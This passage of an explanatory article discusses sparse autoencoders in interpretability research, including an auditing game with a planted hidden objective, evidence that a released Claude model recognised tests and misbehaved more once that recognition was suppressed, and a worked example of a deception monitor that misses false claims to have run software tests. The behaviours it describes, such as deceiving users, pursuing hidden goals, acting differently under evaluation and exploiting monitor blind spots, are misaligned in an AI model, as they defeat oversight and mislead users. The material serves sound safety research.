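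Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is logically correct, since "harmful" might combine dozens of true features. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that the team had based its decision on many failed applications and on known defects such as absorption, and that a large gap on a task people care about is still evidence against SAEs.

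As of late 2026, the result for known concepts still stands. Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs, accept it and explain it partly by the fact that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from. They also point to newer positive results on known concepts, especially where cost matters. The Google DeepMind team has moved further away from full decompositions. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for judging interpretability methods by measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals.

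### Finding concepts nobody specified

In all these comparisons, the researcher specifies the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs when the concept is unknown and the goal is to find it. Someone who wants to know which concepts make a headline popular, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem, can't train a probe because they don't yet have a concept to label.

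This argument holds despite most of the negative results, because researchers here use latents only to find candidates, and lose only the time it takes to reject a false one. It doesn't establish that SAEs are the best source of candidates. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, with methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The researchers had planted the objective, so they could confirm the answers. But Marks, who worked on the game, later acknowledged that ordinary semantic search through the training data was a good baseline there. An auditor without that data could not use this method.

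Anthropic also used SAEs on a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 system card compared latents from before and after the later stages of training. Several latents that had become more active concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers then suppressed directions connected with this recognition, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Without this experiment, the finding would have rested only on the latents' labels. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on this problem as a case in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. The SAE latents were thus useful for deciding what to test, though much of the testing could be done with simpler directions.

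Marks sees another use when the concept is known but no data isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier learned professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together. Researchers removed the latents that looked related to gender, without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved effective too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks has in mind the harder case of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. Labelled examples can't separate the two if both models always give the same answers.

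### A monitor for deception

Suppose an auditor uses the mixed latent from the steering example to monitor 10,000 conversations. The model deceives its user in 50 of them, and another 1,000 contain harmless role-play. In 20 of the 50, the model falsely claims to have run a software test. The SAE has a separate latent for such claims, and because of absorption, the mixed latent does not activate on them.

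With a low threshold, the monitor flags the other 30 deceptions and all 1,000 cases of role-play, so only about one alarm in 34 is correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more deceptions. If the strengths of both features are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, role-play produces activations of up to 0.9, and only deceptions stronger than 1.125 exceed that. A monitor without false alarms would therefore catch about 11 of the 50 deceptions.

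At the low threshold, the monitor leaves 8,970 conversations unflagged, and 20 of them contain deception. The chance of deception is therefore 0.22% in an unflagged conversation, compared with 0.5% overall. The lack of a flag gives no reassurance about false claims about tests. Their share is slightly higher among unflagged conversations (0.22%) than overall (0.20%), because the monitor flags none of the conversations that contain them. The steering test would not have revealed either problem.

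Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a real latent from Gemma 2 9B. The latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 (chance is 0.5), and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed this failure.

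A linear probe could do better in the deception example, because the model's activation still contains the deception direction even when absorption removes it from the SAE's code. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. But a probe can also mix features if its examples mix them. If every deceptive example came from asking the model to play a liar, and the honest ones contained no role-play, the difference of means would be $(1,1)$, which responds to role-play as strongly as to deception. The auditor needs harmless role-play among the negative examples and several kinds of deception among the positive ones.

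The same examples show how much an inactive latent lowers the chance of deception. If a monitor with the same number of false alarms were active on 95% of deceptions, finding it inactive would lower the chance of deception from 0.5% to about 0.03%, provided that the deceptions that occur in use resemble the labelled ones.
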